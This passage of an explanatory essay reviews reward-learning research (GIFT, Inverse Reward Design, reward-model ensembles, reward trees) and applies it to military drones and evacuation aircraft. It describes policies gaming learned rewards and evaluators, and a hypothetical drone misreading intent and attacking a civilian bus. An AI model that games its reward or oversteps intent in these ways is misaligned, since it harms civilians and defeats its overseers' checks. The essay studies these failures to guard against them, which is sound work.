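GIFT would probably not have prevented the feeding failure. It substitutes objects but does not change positions or movements, so if the original reward favours moving a spoon past the mouth, the adjusted one will favour moving a fork past it. Amin and colleagues prove a limit on the error that substitution can add, but they measure that error against the original reward's score for the new scene, not against what the person wanted.

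The method also cannot abstain when the language model is uncertain. Amin and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with intents that are too broad or too narrow and the need for correct object labels. Putting a paintbrush in a bag fits both "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies", but only the first includes clay. When the demonstrations fit more than one intent, the model relies on common-sense assumptions that the demonstrator may not share.

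### A written commander's intent

Military orders usually include a commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and intended outcome, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan no longer fits. Such a statement could perhaps replace the motive that GIFT has to infer. This is an extrapolation from the method, since Amin and colleagues studied household objects and do not discuss military orders.

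The idea is attractive because the language model would no longer have to infer a purpose from a few movements, and a commander could change the purpose by writing a new sentence. An intent describes what a particular mission should achieve, unlike In the Moment's attributes, which describe how a medic tends to decide on any mission.

However, a one-sentence instruction seldom specifies how much each goal matters relative to the others. "Get the supplies to the town by dark" doesn't specify how many trucks the convoy escort may risk to save an hour, so that trade-off would still come from the old demonstrations, even if the new mission called for a different one.

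Misreading a commander's intent could do much more harm than misreading how someone wants a bag packed. Suppose an armed drone learned its reward in exercises where enemy gun trucks blocked a supply road, and destroying them scored highly. The commander writes "keep the road open", and the model interprets this as removing whatever blocks it. When a civilian bus breaks down on the road, the model matches it to a gun truck, and this substitution wrongly gives an attack on the bus the full score that was right for gun trucks.

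If the model infers too narrow an intent, such as stopping only gun trucks, it might label a motorcycle carrying a rocket launcher a distractor. It is also risky to label people the drone should protect as distractors. Ignoring an irrelevant object is harmless when packing a bag, but a drone that ignores an ambulance has no reason to avoid hitting it.

One misreading can also spoil many matches. Amin and colleagues ran the matching ten times and kept the most common answer, which removes occasional errors but not consistent ones. A better safeguard is that people can read the substitutions. A staff officer who saw "stopped bus: treat as gun truck" would strike it out immediately. This works for objects listed before the mission, but not for one that the drone meets ten seconds before it has to act.

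### Treating the reward as evidence about training

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses rewards written by designers who did not foresee every condition. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and forgets that it might meet lava. The reward shows what the designer wanted on grass and dirt, but a robot that follows it literally will treat lava as permitted because the reward doesn't cover it.

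Their method instead asks which true rewards would have led a competent designer to write this one for the training environment. If w stands for a candidate set of true weights,

P(w | written reward, training environment) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) ÷ Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible the weights w seemed beforehand. φ contains the average feature values, such as metres of grass crossed, that the written reward produces in training, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true weights. β is the designer's assumed skill, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. If training contains no lava, the lava entry in φ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight is then always multiplied by zero, so it stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

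To account for this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of plausible weights and have the robot choose the plan whose worst score across the sample is highest. Planning for the average would discard the uncertainty, as happened with the convoy escort trained on randomly drawn weights.

The convoy example shows how this can help. Every w from 0 to 1 fitted the pilots' choices, where w was the weight on trucks lost and 1 − w the weight on minutes near the enemy. Chasing the bait loses four trucks and gives nine minutes near the enemy, so its worst score is −4, when w = 1. Staying with the convoy loses no trucks and gives two minutes, so its worst score is 0. The drone stays because that worst score is higher, even though the right w is still unknown.

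But the result depends on which value is set to zero. If engineers record minutes relative to the longest flight, nine minutes becomes 0 and two becomes −7. For any single w, the difference between the two plans' scores is unchanged. But the worst score for staying is now −7 and the worst for chasing is still −4, so the drone chases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this problem and tried several reference points. Typical training behaviour worked best in their tests, though they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

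The evidence for this method comes from small grid maps. Robots that used it entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when no sensor was designed to detect lava. All the robots did worse when software first classified every patch of ground as grass, dirt or target, because the software sometimes labelled lava as a target. In many military systems, a detector similarly assigns objects to known classes before they are scored. If it labels an unfamiliar vehicle as a tank, the label hides the fact that the vehicle is unfamiliar, so the method can't make the system more cautious about it.

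The method also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the designer's errors aren't systematic. The method might have kept the feeding robot in front of the patient's face, but only if some candidate reward penalised moving past the mouth. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach by letting a designer write a separate reward for each training environment, then combining these rewards into one estimate of the true reward. That might have suited the ReLeGSim team, whose single reward became unwieldy.

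### Reward models that agree on the wrong answer

Engineers can also train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Suppose five models all give a familiar evacuation plan 0.7, while four of them give an unfamiliar plan 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.2. The unfamiliar plan has the higher average, 0.76, but subtracting the standard deviation of 0.28 leaves 0.48, so the familiar plan wins. If the fifth model had made the same mistake as the others, the unfamiliar plan would have scored 0.9 with no penalty and won.

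Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested such ensembles on language models. Their reward models learned from the same human preferences and differed only in their random starting points. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data but disagreed on text optimized to score highly on one of them, which is the kind of disagreement an ensemble needs.

In one summarization test, the program generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest score. Its choices beat the original system's summaries 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five models that shared their initial training on general text, and 90 percent with five that were each given that training separately. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

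Other errors remained because every member of the ensemble shared them. Only about 8 percent of the answers in the human preference data were lists, but about half of the model's answers were lists after it was trained against the ensemble. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but that far from the training data their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

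Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why more models may not help. If J models make errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the variance to a quarter of a single model's. In one test, four models reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would, which implies an error correlation (ρ) of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would do no better than about 1.8 independent ones.

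They also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. If every model overrates a plan by 0.3, the scores are identical to those for a plan that is actually 0.3 better. Distinguishing the two requires outside evidence, such as a measured result or a judge whose errors have a different source. In their tests on mathematics problems, ensembles of five models still chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

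*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit for a language model trained against several evaluators. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising.

Shared bias seems especially likely with military data, because it comes from few independent sources. Five reward models trained on the US Army's evacuation exercise would probably all favour aircraft. Training one of them on another army's records would be more useful than adding five more models trained on the same exercise.

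### A reward that a pilot can read

A decision tree can help explain what a reward has learned, which disagreement doesn't. In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), Bewley, Lawry and colleagues from the University of Bristol and the defence company Thales replaced the neural network with such a tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. For example, one branch might give a low reward if the aircraft is below an altitude of 50.

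The method first uses the rankings to give each flight an overall score. Each end point of the tree, called a leaf, then gets an average of those scores, with more weight for flights that spent longer in the conditions the leaf describes. To grow the tree, the method adds whichever question most reduces the number of wrongly predicted rankings, and it later removes questions that contribute little.

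The trees were tested on three simulated tasks with two aircraft: joining a formation, chasing a turning aircraft, and landing. Each tree learned from 1,000 comparisons of 200 flights. On a scale from 0 (an agent with the true reward) to 1 (random behaviour), the typical loss with a tree was 0.12 for formation flying, 0.04 for the chase and 0.05 for landing. With neural networks, the loss was almost zero on all three tasks. Performance with the trees fell clearly only when about 20 percent of the comparisons were wrong.

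The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves, few enough for an expert to check. It had learned the danger of flying below 50 but not the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, since the shortest distance in any of its questions was 43.3. It also used features that played no part in the true reward, which Bewley and colleagues recognise as causal confusion. One leaf gave a suspiciously high reward for being far away, and they traced it to a single moment in one otherwise good flight, which would be very hard to do with a neural network.

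Trees also limit how much the reward can grow outside the training range, because each leaf gives a fixed value. An arm that spins ten times faster than any in training earns no more than the value of the leaf for the highest speeds. That value may still be wrong, but the policy gains nothing by spinning the arm even faster.

Bewley and colleagues could spot the missing distance because they had written the true reward themselves. A program using that reward also supplied all the comparisons, and they left tests with real people for later work. A pilot reading the tree could check it only against experience. The pilot would probably notice an absurd rule but could more easily overlook a missing one, especially a rule about civilians when the simulator has none. Short trees also need meaningful inputs such as altitude and distance, because a tree that split on individual pixels in a drone's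 camera image would be unreadable.

### Caution when time is short

An obvious response to all these weaknesses is to keep a system close to familiar conditions, or to have it ask a person when it leaves them. Tien and colleagues tried a version of each. For the first, they subtracted points when the robot's behaviour looked unlike the training runs, using a separate program to measure the difference. The policy learned to exploit that program too, and performance got worse.

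They also collected new rankings during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, ranked them with the true reward and updated the learned one. The learned reward still ranked runs accurately, but the policy still did badly. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and more rounds or better-chosen runs might have worked. But these rankings contained no human error, so asking people for more rankings is not a reliable fix by itself.

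Caution also has drawbacks when the system is in use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will also avoid good ones, and they hope it could ask the designer questions instead. An evacuation aircraft built this way might reject a safe landing site in a car park because no exercise had included one. One of their reference points makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. That is sensible on a grid map, but an aircraft that waits over a front line uses fuel and may be shot down.

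Whether an aircraft should ask an operator before landing at an unfamiliar site depends on how long the answer takes. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that landing would cause a death, and each minute of delay lowers a wounded soldier's chance of survival by one percentage point. If an operator who always judges correctly answers in four minutes, the delay causes an expected loss of 0.04 lives, but asking prevents an expected loss of 0.10. If jamming stretches the wait to 20 minutes, the expected loss from the delay rises to 0.20, so the aircraft should land without asking. None of the experiments described in this section tested deferral under this kind of time pressure.

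The rule also needs a good estimate of that 10 percent. If five reward models share a bias and all rate the site as safe, the estimated risk will be close to zero and the aircraft will land without asking. Deferral therefore works best for errors that the models don't share.

Operators can run out of time even with a perfect radio link. An operator supervising five drones, each sending a question every six minutes, gets 50 questions an hour. If each takes a minute to answer, only ten minutes are left for everything else, and answers given at that pace may not be much better than the drones' own decisions. An enemy could add to the load with cheap decoys unlike anything in the training data.

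Commanders could reduce the number of questions by choosing a fallback for each mission in advance. A weapon that holds fire when the right action is uncertain avoids an irreversible mistake, but the delay may endanger the troops it is protecting. For an evacuation aircraft, flying to a site that the crew approved earlier may be safer than waiting. Engineers can also show officers simulated situations in which candidate rewards conflict. This moves many questions to the planning stage, when officers have hours instead of seconds to answer.
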